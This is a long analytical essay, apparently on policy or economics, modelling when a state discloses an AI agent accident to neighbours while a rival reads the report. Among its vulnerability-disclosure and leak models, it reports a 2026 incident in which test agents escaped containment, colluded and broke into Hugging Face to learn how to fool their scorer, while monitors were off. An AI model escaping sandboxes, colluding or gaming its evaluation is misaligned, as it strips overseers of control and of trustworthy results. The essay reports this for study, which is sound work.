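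If the reassuring half of the result holds, exposure can benefit the leader. In the second row of the table, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.74 to 1 when both capabilities become public, a gain of 0.26. In the first row it falls from 0.74 to 0.11, a loss of 0.63. Applying these figures to voluntary disclosure is an inference, since Emery-Xu and colleagues fix what each state knows and leave voluntary disclosure to later work. Orland's report would also reveal only Orland's capability, and Orland might not know whether Varn is close behind.

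If the exposure cost is negative, the rule for full reporting always holds, and Orland would want to report every accident. Tessia would then have to worry about exaggeration instead of concealment. An accident can advertise Orland's capabilities more convincingly than a boast, because Tessia's hospitals can confirm the break-in. But when capabilities are private, weak states cut the most corners, so Varn might take an accident as a sign that Orland is behind and desperate.

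Military planners have long had to choose between impressing a rival and keeping a capability effective. According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A rival can counter a single unknown software flaw by patching it, but may be unable to counter an AI agent's ability to find such flaws, because no patch stops the agent from finding another. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal a capability to make its competitors spend money on defences against a threat they only partly understand. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the successes of this approach against the Soviet Union.

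These states chose what to show and when, but Orland can't choose when an accident happens, and the accident may reveal something Orland was saving for later. Even planned revelations can go wrong. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) warns that, unless the United States reforms its planning, revealing disruptive weapons during a crisis will fail or have unintended consequences.

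### A weakness the rival can attack

A report of a software flaw is the clearest case of a warning that helps both sides, because users need to know about the flaw to close it and attackers need to know about it to use it. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two hostile states that rely on the same software. A state that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, who fixes it at once for everybody, or keep it for an attack. If only one state holds a flaw, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If nobody reports the flaw, both also lose δ (delta), the harm that criminals do with it. Neither state knows whether the other found the flaw first.

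If the two are equally good at finding flaws and δ is 0.2, the average payoffs are as follows, with Orland's first.

| | Varn reports | Varn hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Orland reports | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| Orland hoards | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Orland does better by hoarding the flaws it finds, whatever Varn does, and the same is true of Varn. So both hoard and get −0.2 each, when they would each get 0 if both reported. They can't settle on mutual reporting at any δ below 1. If Varn always reports what it finds, then any flaw Orland finds still open is one Varn hasn't found yet, so Orland can safely keep it to itself.

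If two states are equally skilled, one of them reports once δ exceeds a third. If Orland is twice as likely as Varn to find a flaw first, Varn stops hoarding when δ passes 0.2, while Orland would keep hoarding until δ passed 0.5 if Varn also hoarded. The weaker state therefore makes everyone safer, to its own disadvantage. In a second version of the game, where states attack, the state that is quicker to strike never reports.

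Hoarding is also less attractive if the other side is likely to find the same flaw. If the probability of that is r, two equally skilled states both hoard as long as δ is no more than (1 − r)/(1 + r). Moore and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's flaws from 2002 to 2004, in which someone else found and reported the same flaw before it became public about 8 per cent of the time. At that rate, states would hoard until δ reached 0.85. If r were 0.9, they would hoard only until δ reached 0.05. AI tools that search the same programs on both sides could well raise r, which would make secret flaws less valuable, so states would lose less by reporting them.

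The game adds a possible second loss for Orland, beyond what Varn learns. If Orland's intelligence service was already using the flaw in the remote-access software, reporting the flaw would also deprive the service of a tool. The agent's break-in reduces this second loss, because it left traces of the flaw in Tessia's logs and Tessia may find the flaw anyway.

The United States has a formal procedure for such decisions, the vulnerabilities equities process. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a board where intelligence agencies sit with civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. The board weighs how many people use the product and how badly an attack could hurt them against how useful the flaw is for spying, policing or military operations. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and every year the board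 is supposed to reconsider the flaws it has withheld. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can restrict what it may disclose.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The National Security Agency (NSA) said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. One flaw the agency had kept was in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft fixed it in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's stolen tool for exploiting it. In May, the WannaCry program used the same flaw to disable computers around the world that did not have the fix, including many in British hospitals.

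Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before there is a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

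In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that China-based hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the rule. Neither source traced a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack, so the evidence shows that the security services have the opportunity to exploit reported flaws but only suggests that they do.

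If Varn has a 48-hour rule like this one, and the maker of the remote-access software also sells it there, a confidential warning from Orland to the maker could reach Varn's government well before there is a fix.

### How soon attacks follow a fix

In Moore and colleagues' game, a report closes the flaw immediately. In reality, users need time to install the fix, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, so the harm from the warning depends largely on which group is faster.

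*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a 2023 report by two British agencies that criminals commonly have a working attack within a week of a critical fix's release, while a tenth of devices may still lack the fix after four months. In an older study of 18 flaws that attackers had been using secretly, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 once the flaws became public.

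*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of European product-security law, uses data from a project called Zero Day Clock to show that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first attack fell from 771 days for flaws published in 2018 to zero for those published in 2025 and 2026. These figures do not show that every warning now sets off an attack the same day. The median includes flaws that attackers were already using when the warning came out, and those attackers learned nothing from it. The data also cover only flaws that somebody has exploited so far. A flaw published in 2025 but first attacked in 2028 is not yet counted, which pulls the recent medians down.

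The dates themselves are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) traced them to their origins in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* and found that, of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, only 590 also had a dated fix. For most of the 3,758, the recorded date of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and for 1,041 it was a day when a catalogue entered or imported a whole backlog. Among the flaws whose two dates could be put in order, the fix came first for 307, by a median of 188 days, and the exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. The 188 days mostly reflect how slowly catalogues list flaws. These records therefore can't show how long a typical fix is public before the first attack on those who haven't installed it.

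A better test is whether more warnings lead to more attacks. Mosk (2026) was able to test this in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had given a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessors. The firms used it to check their own programs. Mosk compared them with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models.

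The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of exploited flaws did not change, although it should have risen if publishing flaws mainly helped attackers. The share that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using when the firms published them, so the model probably helped the firms find flaws before attackers did.

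This is encouraging for anyone deciding whether to issue a warning, but Anthropic chose the firms, and the Chinese ones work under the different disclosure rules described above. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes. Orland's flaw is also unusual. Attackers ignore most published flaws, perhaps because they can't tell which are worth the trouble, but they can tell that this one is from the report that an agent used it to enter two networks.

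It is still unclear whether AI has shortened the time from fix to attack, though it certainly has the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI models' skill at finding flaws, cites an October 2026 Epoch AI publication titled "Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap" (open-weight models are ones that anyone can download). But *Certifying Ghosts* concedes that the Zero Day Clock data do not prove that AI caused the change. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that known flaws and slow patching remain central when attackers exploit software flaws to get into companies, so AI may help defenders most by speeding up repairs. Mosk's results come from months when defenders had the best model and attackers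 did not, so they may not last once attackers have something as good.

### What this means for AI incidents

The evidence on software flaws applies fairly directly to incidents in which an AI agent breaks into ordinary computers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, they used the kind of openings that engineers can close. A weakness in the AI itself may take longer to repair. If a report described a type of instruction that makes an agent ignore its limits, the laboratory might have to retrain the model, and competitors' models might have the same weakness. There seem to be no measurements of how quickly attackers act on such reports.

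The behaviour of companies offers a clue about disclosing ability. Anthropic publicised what Mythos Preview could do but refused to release it generally, which kept back most of what a competitor could copy. In Jansen's terms, it kept κ low, which is when disclosure benefits the firm. But a company also wins customers by looking capable, an incentive that a state lacks when it has just lost control of an agent.

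Least is known about how much a competitor can copy from an incident report. One historical comparison is Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Those spies delivered designs over several years. An accident report of a few pages would normally reveal much less, unless the main secret was that something could be done at all.

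The race model's prediction also depends on each side's belief about the gap between them, and on whether that gap is too wide to close by cutting corners. Mosk cites independent evaluations that put the Chinese models of the period well behind Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. A gap that wide might make an American report less likely to speed up the race, but the evaluations don't measure what each side believes or whether cutting corners could close the gap.

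## How much a warning can leave out

Besides repairing the laboratory first, Orland can reduce the harm from exposure by putting less in the report. The extreme case is a coarse notice, which gives instructions but omits how severe the accident was and how it happened. Such a notice works only if Tessia can protect itself with the instructions alone and Varn does not conclude from the notice that the laboratory is worth attacking.

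### Who needs which part of a report

| Field | Who needs it, and when | What Orland can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Hospitals and the electricity distributor, that night | The reason for each step |
| When | The same, that night | The time of the shutdown |
| What is affected | The same, that night | Systems the agent tried to enter and failed |
| Cause | The maker of the remote-access software, that night; other laboratories, within weeks | Everything, in the hospitals' version |
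| Abilities shown | Tessia's government, when it next plans its defences | The tools and instructions the agent had |
| Security failure | Anyone who runs similar tests, within weeks | Everything, until Orland has repaired it |

Some of these omissions do Tessia no harm. The agent's programs are still running there, so engineers have to search their logs from ten on Tuesday night to the present, regardless of when Orland shut the agent down. Orland can therefore leave out that it did so at noon on Wednesday, which would show how slow its staff were to notice.

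The instructions themselves reveal something about the flaw, though. If Orland tells hospitals to switch off remote access, Varn's engineers know where to look. Orland could hide its location by telling hospitals to switch off file sharing and email as well, but doctors would then lose two services that were never in danger.

A warning about radiation can more easily leave out details of its source. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after Chernobyl. Article 2 applies when an accident may send a dangerous amount of radioactive material into another country. The country where the accident happened must immediately tell those that may be affected what happened, when and, "where appropriate", exactly where. It must then promptly send them any data listed in Article 5 that it has.

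Five of the eight items in Article 5 concern what happens outside the site: the make-up of the release, the weather and water conditions, radiation measurements, protective measures, and how the release will probably behave. The other three are the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, and the cause and likely course of the accident as they bear on the release. A neighbour can shelter its people from a radioactive cloud without learning much about the reactor. Tessia's equivalent of the cloud is the flaw and the programs the agent left behind, and both show some of what Orland's agent can do.

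The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste, transport and the radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and spacecraft, but not nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, countries "may" notify others of accidents outside the duty, so reporting is voluntary for weapons accidents, which are likely to reveal the most. The duty does seem to include submarine reactors, since it covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Rivals may also read what a country sends, because the International Atomic Energy Agency passes notifications on to all its members and gives the fuller data to any that ask. The sender can supply that data in confidence.

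In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Only seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, and much of the information about the AI model and its data is optional. The framework is mainly meant to help governments compare incidents and spot risky systems. That takes longer than Tessia has, so a form for Tessia would need to begin with the action to take.

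### One notice for accidents of different severity

Suppose that Orland sends Tessia the same notice after every accident up to some severity x, and that the notice protects Tessia as well as a full report would. In the worked model, Varn exploits accidents from K = 0.3 up and acts on a suspicion only if it is at least t = 0.2 sure. Severities are equally likely, so the chance that a notice conceals an accident worth exploiting is

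(x − 0.3)/x

Varn stays away as long as this is no more than t, which gives

x ≤ 0.3/(1 − t)

With Varn's threshold t at 0.2, x can reach 0.375. If t were 0.5, x could reach 0.6 and the notice would cover the whole hidden range. The threshold would be 0.5 if Varn still lost 1 on each probe but gained 2 instead of 5 when there was something to exploit, perhaps because Orland guarded the laboratory better.

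| Varn's threshold (t) | The notice covers accidents up to | Still hidden | Protection Tessia loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice available | | 0.3 to 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Nothing | 0% |

The notice achieves little at 0.2 because it reveals that there has been an accident. When Orland is silent and q is 0.1, Varn's suspicion is only 3.2 per cent, because there may have been no accident that month. After a notice, only the minor accidents that get the same notice can hide the serious ones.

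Orland could restore the cover by also sending notices in months without an accident. Of the 100 accidents in 1,000 months, 70 are worth exploiting. If Orland sent the same notice after all 100 and in another 250 months chosen at random, Varn's suspicion would be 70/350, or 20 per cent, and Orland would not need to hide any accident. Tessia would act on 350 notices, 250 of them needlessly. Hospitals might accept that if the notice asked them to change a few passwords, but not if it asked them to go offline.

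### Why the notice needs a binding form

Suppose, more realistically, that a notice protects Tessia only 80 per cent as well as a full report, because its engineers have to guess what they are looking for. After an accident of 0.2, Orland gains 1.6 from a notice and 2 from a full report, which Varn ignores because the accident isn't worth exploiting. Orland therefore sends a full report after every accident below 0.3. It then sends notices only about accidents worth exploiting, so Varn acts on all of them. A notice now protects Orland no better than a full report would, and Orland goes back to hiding accidents between 0.3 and 0.6.

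Severe accidents cause the opposite problem. After an accident of severity 0.9, a full report leaves Orland with 3, while a notice would leave Orland with 7.2 if Varn ignored it. Orland would therefore send the notice if it could choose. But if it sent a notice after every accident, 70 per cent of notices would conceal something worth exploiting.

The notice therefore needs a rule that requires the common form for every accident below x, even if the sender would be happy to say more, and a full report for every accident above x, even if the sender would prefer the form. Breaches below x are easy to catch, because everyone can see a report that says too much. But if the sender uses the form after an accident at 0.9, nobody can tell from the notice that it should have reported in full.

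Orland would accept such a rule before it knew what accidents it would have. With t at 0.5, Orland loses an average of 0.09 per accident from weaker protection after minor accidents and gains 1.08 from warnings it would otherwise not have sent. Tessia would lose 7 per cent of the protection from full reporting instead of 27. With t at 0.2, the benefits are small: Orland gains 0.20 and loses 0.09, and Tessia loses 25 per cent of its protection instead of 27. If the notice had given Tessia less than 64 per cent of the protection of a full report, Tessia would have been better off without the rule.

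A full report that follows later could enforce the upper end. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest something similar for AI companies, though for a different reason. Where quick reporting would interfere with handling an incident, they would require only a simple notice at first, then a thorough report once the incident is over or officials ask for it. By then, Orland would have disconnected the update server and the software's maker would have fixed the flaw. But the later report would still reveal what the agent could do, so a sender that expected this might hide the accident.

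### Vague statements without a rule

Firms sometimes stay vague even when no rule requires it. In Newman and Sansing's 1993 model, a firm wants its shareholder, who uses its statements to make plans, to be well informed, but a possible entrant reads the same statements and nobody can check them.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this works. A firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its shareholder plans for whatever value the firm's statement suggests. The shareholder loses 1 if the plan is off by 0.1, 4 if it is off by 0.2, and 9 if it is off by 0.3. The entrant comes in if it expects the value to be at least 0.7, and its entry makes the shareholder lose 4.

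Exact statements would not be credible. A firm worth 0.75 would claim to be worth 0.69, since the shareholder's plans would hardly suffer and the entrant would stay away. But the following statements are credible:

| True value | What the firm says | Shareholder plans for | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | "Below 0.4" | 0.2 | Stays out |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | "Between 0.4 and 0.8" | 0.6 | Stays out |
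| Above 0.8 | The exact value | The exact value | Enters |

The firm worth 0.75 says "between 0.4 and 0.8". The shareholder loses 2.25 from poor planning but avoids losing 4 from entry. If a firm worth 0.85 said the same, the shareholder would lose 6.25, so the firm gives its exact value and accepts the competition. A firm worth exactly 0.8 does equally well either way. The two ranges have to be equally wide, because otherwise firms near 0.4 would prefer the range that doesn't contain their value.

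No treaty enforces this arrangement. The most valuable firms stay out of the middle range because the shareholder needs accurate plans, much as a state might want its neighbour to know about a catastrophe. A firm worth 0.3 would gladly give its exact value, since that would not attract the entrant, but it can't prove that it isn't worth 0.75. If it could, it would leave the range, just as Orland would abandon the coarse notice after a minor accident if it could hand over its logs. A coarse notice is therefore more likely to last without a rule when severity is a matter of judgement than when the sender can prove it.

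### Two parties who talk in front of an observer

A single notice has to say enough for every reader, whereas in a conversation each side can hold back what the other turns out not to need. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2021) studies two people who want the same thing and each hold half the information they need for a decision. An observer with different interests can read everything they say, understands it as well as they do, and may object to their decision.

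In their example, one manager knows the benefit of a new mine and another knows its environmental cost. The benefit and the cost are each equally likely to be 0, ½ or 1. The managers want the mine if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. The public wants it only if the benefit is larger, and objects if it thinks the benefit probably isn't larger. The managers therefore have to approve the mines whose benefit equals their cost without letting the public identify them.

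The simplest plan fails. Suppose the first manager announces the benefit and the second then decides. If the benefit is 0, the second will approve the mine only if the cost is also 0, so the approval itself reveals that the mine merely breaks even. The following conversation avoids this:

1. If the benefit is ½, the first manager says so. The second rejects the mine if the cost is 1 and otherwise accepts it without saying whether the cost is 0 or ½.
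2. If the benefit is 0 or 1, the first manager asks only what the second thinks. The second accepts the mine if the cost is 0, and the first then keeps the benefit secret.
3. If the cost is ½ or 1, the second says only that it is not low. The first then accepts the mine if the benefit is 1 and rejects it if the benefit is 0.

However the managers reach an approval, the public sees an even chance that the mine is worth more than it costs, which doesn't justify an objection. So the managers make the same decisions they would have made in private.

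In general, given everything said and the decision to go ahead, the observer must think the decision at least as likely to suit it as not. An earlier version of the paper, Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2020), proves that in its main model such a conversation takes at least three rounds and needs no encryption. The conversation becomes impossible if too few of the cases suit the observer, because the two sides then can't group the cases that don't suit it with enough that do. It can also fail if the two sides' information doesn't let them group the cases this way.

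This applies only partly to Orland and Tessia. The model would fit quite well if they were deciding whether to disconnect their grids in front of a sceptical public, but Varn has no decision to object to and wants facts it can use. The conversation hides only whether the observer would have opposed the decision, and it reveals a good deal else. For instance, the public learns the mine's benefit exactly whenever it is ½.

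Asking before telling may still be useful. Orland could send Tessia a list of twenty programs and ask which ones its hospitals use. If the remote-access software isn't among them, Orland need not mention the flaw. But each question takes time, and the agent's programs keep running in the meantime.

### What came out after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Its agents got out, used login details that others had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July took control of parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The sender here was a firm with customers to impress and regulators to satisfy, so its choices are only a rough guide to what a state would do.

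| Date | Who disclosed | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; users should replace their access tokens and check their accounts |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had done it during a test, using previously unknown flaws |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The product whose flaw let the agents out; their use of accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A timeline from May, including warning signs that its staff had missed |
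| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI | How the agents worked together, and why |

The first warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, and its instructions to users were close to those of a coarse notice. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users to change their tokens, which they could do even though the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The notice also outlined how the attacker had got in, but only after Hugging Face had closed that route.

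According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not yet know that it was the sender when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen login details. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long after that, so its announcement the next day is weak evidence of what a sender does when it can safely stay silent.

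OpenAI's announcement (2026) immediately disclosed that the models had found and combined previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, and that one of the models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. It did not name the product through which the agents had reached the internet, though OpenAI had told the product's maker about the flaw. The name became public a week later.

OpenAI disclosed the security failure last. In its August report, it admitted that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems between 13 and 19 July. In a summary published the same day as the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said that the monitors that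 read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. By the time it published these details, OpenAI had removed the affected software from that research environment, so a rival who read them could no longer get in the same way.

The outside investigators revealed the most about the agents' abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, points out that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how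 well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security compromise went. Readers therefore must rely on OpenAI's account for most of the containment failure.

The parts that OpenAI held back would mostly have helped a competitor copy its work. It removed details of how it trained and used the main model, and some figures on the scale of the tests and the agents' budgets. METR says this was to protect intellectual property. OpenAI also let the investigators quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had over a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, though METR describes their gist. OpenAI also referred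 to one of the affected services only as "Organization 1".

Like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI disclosed its abilities but withheld much of what a competitor could copy. It disclosed its weaknesses after repairing them, as Orland might. It may also have wanted to reassure regulators and the public by being seen to investigate itself, a motive the models leave out.

On 21 July, OpenAI gave an incomplete first account of the cause, saying that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. A notice sent on the first day loses less by leaving out the cause if the sender would probably get it wrong.

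But other AI laboratories needed the cause more than anything else in the reports. They run similar tests, and could learn that agents with impossible tasks and large budgets look for ways to cheat, and that agents can use shared software to communicate. OpenAI reported that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These laboratories also compete with OpenAI, so the companies being warned overlapped with the rivals being informed.

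Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Those laws define four types of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even when a report is required, it needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also list the questions that the July announcement left open. The August reports answered several, including how long OpenAI took to notice the incident and whether there had been earlier signs.

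OpenAI also could not decide alone how much the public would learn about the attack. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's post-mortem, published on 29 July, contained lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's longer report was almost all text. Tessia's engineers would have the same kind of evidence on their own machines, and could use it to recover and publish some of what Orland left out of its notice, unless Tessia had agreed not to.

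## Warning privately, and what happens when the warning leaks

Orland can limit who reads the report instead of cutting it down. Suppose that on Wednesday afternoon it sends the full report to Tessia's cyber-security agency and says nothing in public. Varn then learns of the accident only if the report leaks, which happens with probability l.

In the worked model, Orland gains 10s by warning Tessia and loses 6 if Varn reads about an accident of severity 0.3 or more. With a private report, the expected loss is 6l, so Orland hides an accident that Varn would exploit only if

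10s < 6l

The hidden range therefore runs from 0.3 to 0.6·l, and it vanishes once l is 0.5 or less.

| Chance of a leak (l) | Hidden range | Protection Tessia loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as publishing) | 0.3 to 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.54 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.36 | 4% |
| 0.5 or less | None | 0% |

So the channel can be quite leaky and Tessia will still get every warning. How leaky depends on the stakes, because in general Orland reports everything if

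l ≤ a·K/C

If Orland would lose 30 if Varn got the report, perhaps because it showed how to copy Orland's best model, the channel could leak at most one time in ten.

Keeping l low is hard because a warning helps only once the people who run the machines have it. Suppose Tessia's agency sends the report to its hospitals, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it to Varn. With 68 hospitals, the chance that at least one leaks it is just under half, and Orland hides nothing. With 150 hospitals, the chance is 78 per cent, and Orland hides accidents from 0.3 to 0.47. Tessia's agency would do better to keep the full report to itself and send the hospitals only instructions.

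Secrecy also changes what Varn infers from a month with no news of an accident. When Orland publishes its reports, Varn hears about the worst accidents. If Orland keeps every warning private and none leaks, Varn hears about nothing, so the chance that an accident worth exploiting has happened in any given month is 0.7q. Varn probes when that chance is above 20 per cent, so it would probe every month if q were above about 0.29. Orland would still warn Tessia, because keeping quiet would not stop the probes, but it would lose 6 after every serious accident, as if it had published the report. Private warnings therefore protect Orland only while Varn thinks accidents are rare.

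### Two kinds of leak

Varn may get hold of the report itself, or it may only notice that Tessia is acting as if it had received one. *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, shows that these two kinds of leak can push a sender in opposite directions. In their model, as in Dye's, a manager may or may not know the firm's value, and a manager who knows it either discloses it or stays silent. If an informed manager stays silent, there is some chance of a leak, which shows investors either the value itself or only that the manager knew it and withheld it.

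The table uses their formula to give the value below which managers hide it. It assumes that four managers in five know the value, that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and that managers care only about today's share price.

| Chance of a leak | Leaks show the value | Leaks show only that the manager knew |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.25 |

If a leak reveals the firm's value, a manager right at the cut-off loses nothing, because investors then pay exactly what the firm is worth. But the possibility of such leaks makes investors less suspicious of silence, since a manager with something to hide would often have been found out. The price of silent firms rises, and more managers hide. If a leak reveals only that the manager knew the value, investors price the firm at the average of the values that managers hide, which is less than a firm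 at the cut-off is worth. Managers near the cut-off disclose to avoid that.

In Orland's case, the second kind of leak happens when Varn sees Tessia's hospitals go offline. Suppose the hospitals visibly switch off remote access in half of the months when Orland warns Tessia, and in one in 100 of the others. In 1,000 months with q at 0.1 and every accident reported, Varn sees 59 shutdowns, and 35 of them follow an accident worth exploiting, so Varn probes after every shutdown. Even if the text of the report never leaks, Varn acts after half of the serious accidents, the most Orland will tolerate. If the text also leaks one time in five, the combined chance of a leak is 0.6, and Orland starts hiding accidents again.

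This treats the two leaks as equally harmful, which they probably aren't, since only the report names the flaw. If Orland lost 2 instead of 6 from a probe without the report, its expected loss would be 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, which is below the 3 at which it would begin to hide accidents.

Orland might also want to explain the shutdown. After a minor accident, it could keep Varn away by publishing proof that the accident was minor. But if it always did this, four in five unexplained shutdowns would follow a serious accident. Ebert and colleagues find the same process among managers who can respond after a leak. Once investors know that a manager is hiding something, every manager in that position discloses, as the restaurants did. Because they can correct the impression later, managers who care about the long-run share price worry less about such leaks and disclose less at the start.

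Tessia could use drills to make its shutdowns less revealing, much as Orland could use needless notices. If Tessia's hospitals also switched off remote access in about 140 of the 900 months without an accident, Varn's suspicion after an unexplained shutdown would fall to 20 per cent.

### What privacy costs

A private warning lacks the check on false alarms that a second listener can provide. If Orland always wants its neighbour Tessia to be more cautious than Tessia would like, Tessia can believe Orland's alarm only when Varn hears it too.

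Other countries lose more. Suppose they use the same remote-access software, but Orland gains nothing from protecting them. When Orland can warn only by publishing, it reports accidents below 0.3 and above 0.6, and other countries get 73 per cent of the protection they would get from full reporting. Once it has a private channel to Tessia with l at 0.5, it has no reason to publish anything above 0.3, since it loses 6 from a public report and only 3 on average from a private one. Tessia's protection rises from 73 to 100 per cent, but everyone else's falls to 9 per cent. If the other countries together have more than about two-fifths as much at stake as Tessia, the private channel does more harm than good. Orland could reduce the harm by also telling the software's maker, who can fix the flaw for everybody.

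When a private warning leaks, Orland may also suspect Tessia. Suppose Orland thinks there is one chance in ten that Tessia's agency is careless. Warnings sent to a careful agency reach Varn one time in five, through spies or visible shutdowns, and those sent to a careless one reach Varn three times in five. After one leak, Orland should put the chance that the agency is careless at 25 per cent, after two at 50 per cent and after three at 75 per cent. It then expects half of its warnings to leak, but still reports everything. After a fourth consecutive leak it begins to hold back, though there is still one chance in ten that the agency is careful. A Tessian minister might prefer Orland to publish the warning, because nobody could then accuse the ministry of leaking it.

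### Warnings through an intermediary

An international agency that passes warnings on can hide who sent them. If it tells Tessia's hospitals about the flaw without naming Orland, Varn learns that some laboratory had an accident, but not which one. If n laboratories are equally likely to be the source, and 70 per cent of accidents are worth exploiting, the chance that any one of them is worth probing is 0.7/n. That is below Varn's threshold only if n is at least four, and fewer than four laboratories may have an agent good enough to have caused the accident.

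The agency can also act on the details without publishing them. Carnegie and Carson argue that this is an overlooked role of international organisations, which they think should protect sensitive information. Scholars have usually valued these bodies for spreading information to everyone. Carnegie and Carson call the necessary rules and equipment a confidentiality system. Without one, governments keep useful evidence to themselves. In the mid-1990s, the United States helped to set up and pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but would not share its evidence linking top leaders to atrocities. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They withheld the evidence, although they recognised that publishing it would help other countries to stop the programme.

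The main test concerns nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, collected data on the intelligence that governments disclosed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They find that once the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In February 1993, for example, the agency's board looked at American satellite photographs of North Korean sites in a closed session.

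This evidence supports the argument, but it comes from one agency. Alarm at a secret weapons programme, for example, may have led governments both to strengthen the agency's safeguards and to share more. Confidential disclosures are also hard to count, since researchers can include only those that later became known.

These states were reporting on others, so the evidence also does not show whether a government would trust the same confidential system with proof of its own accident.

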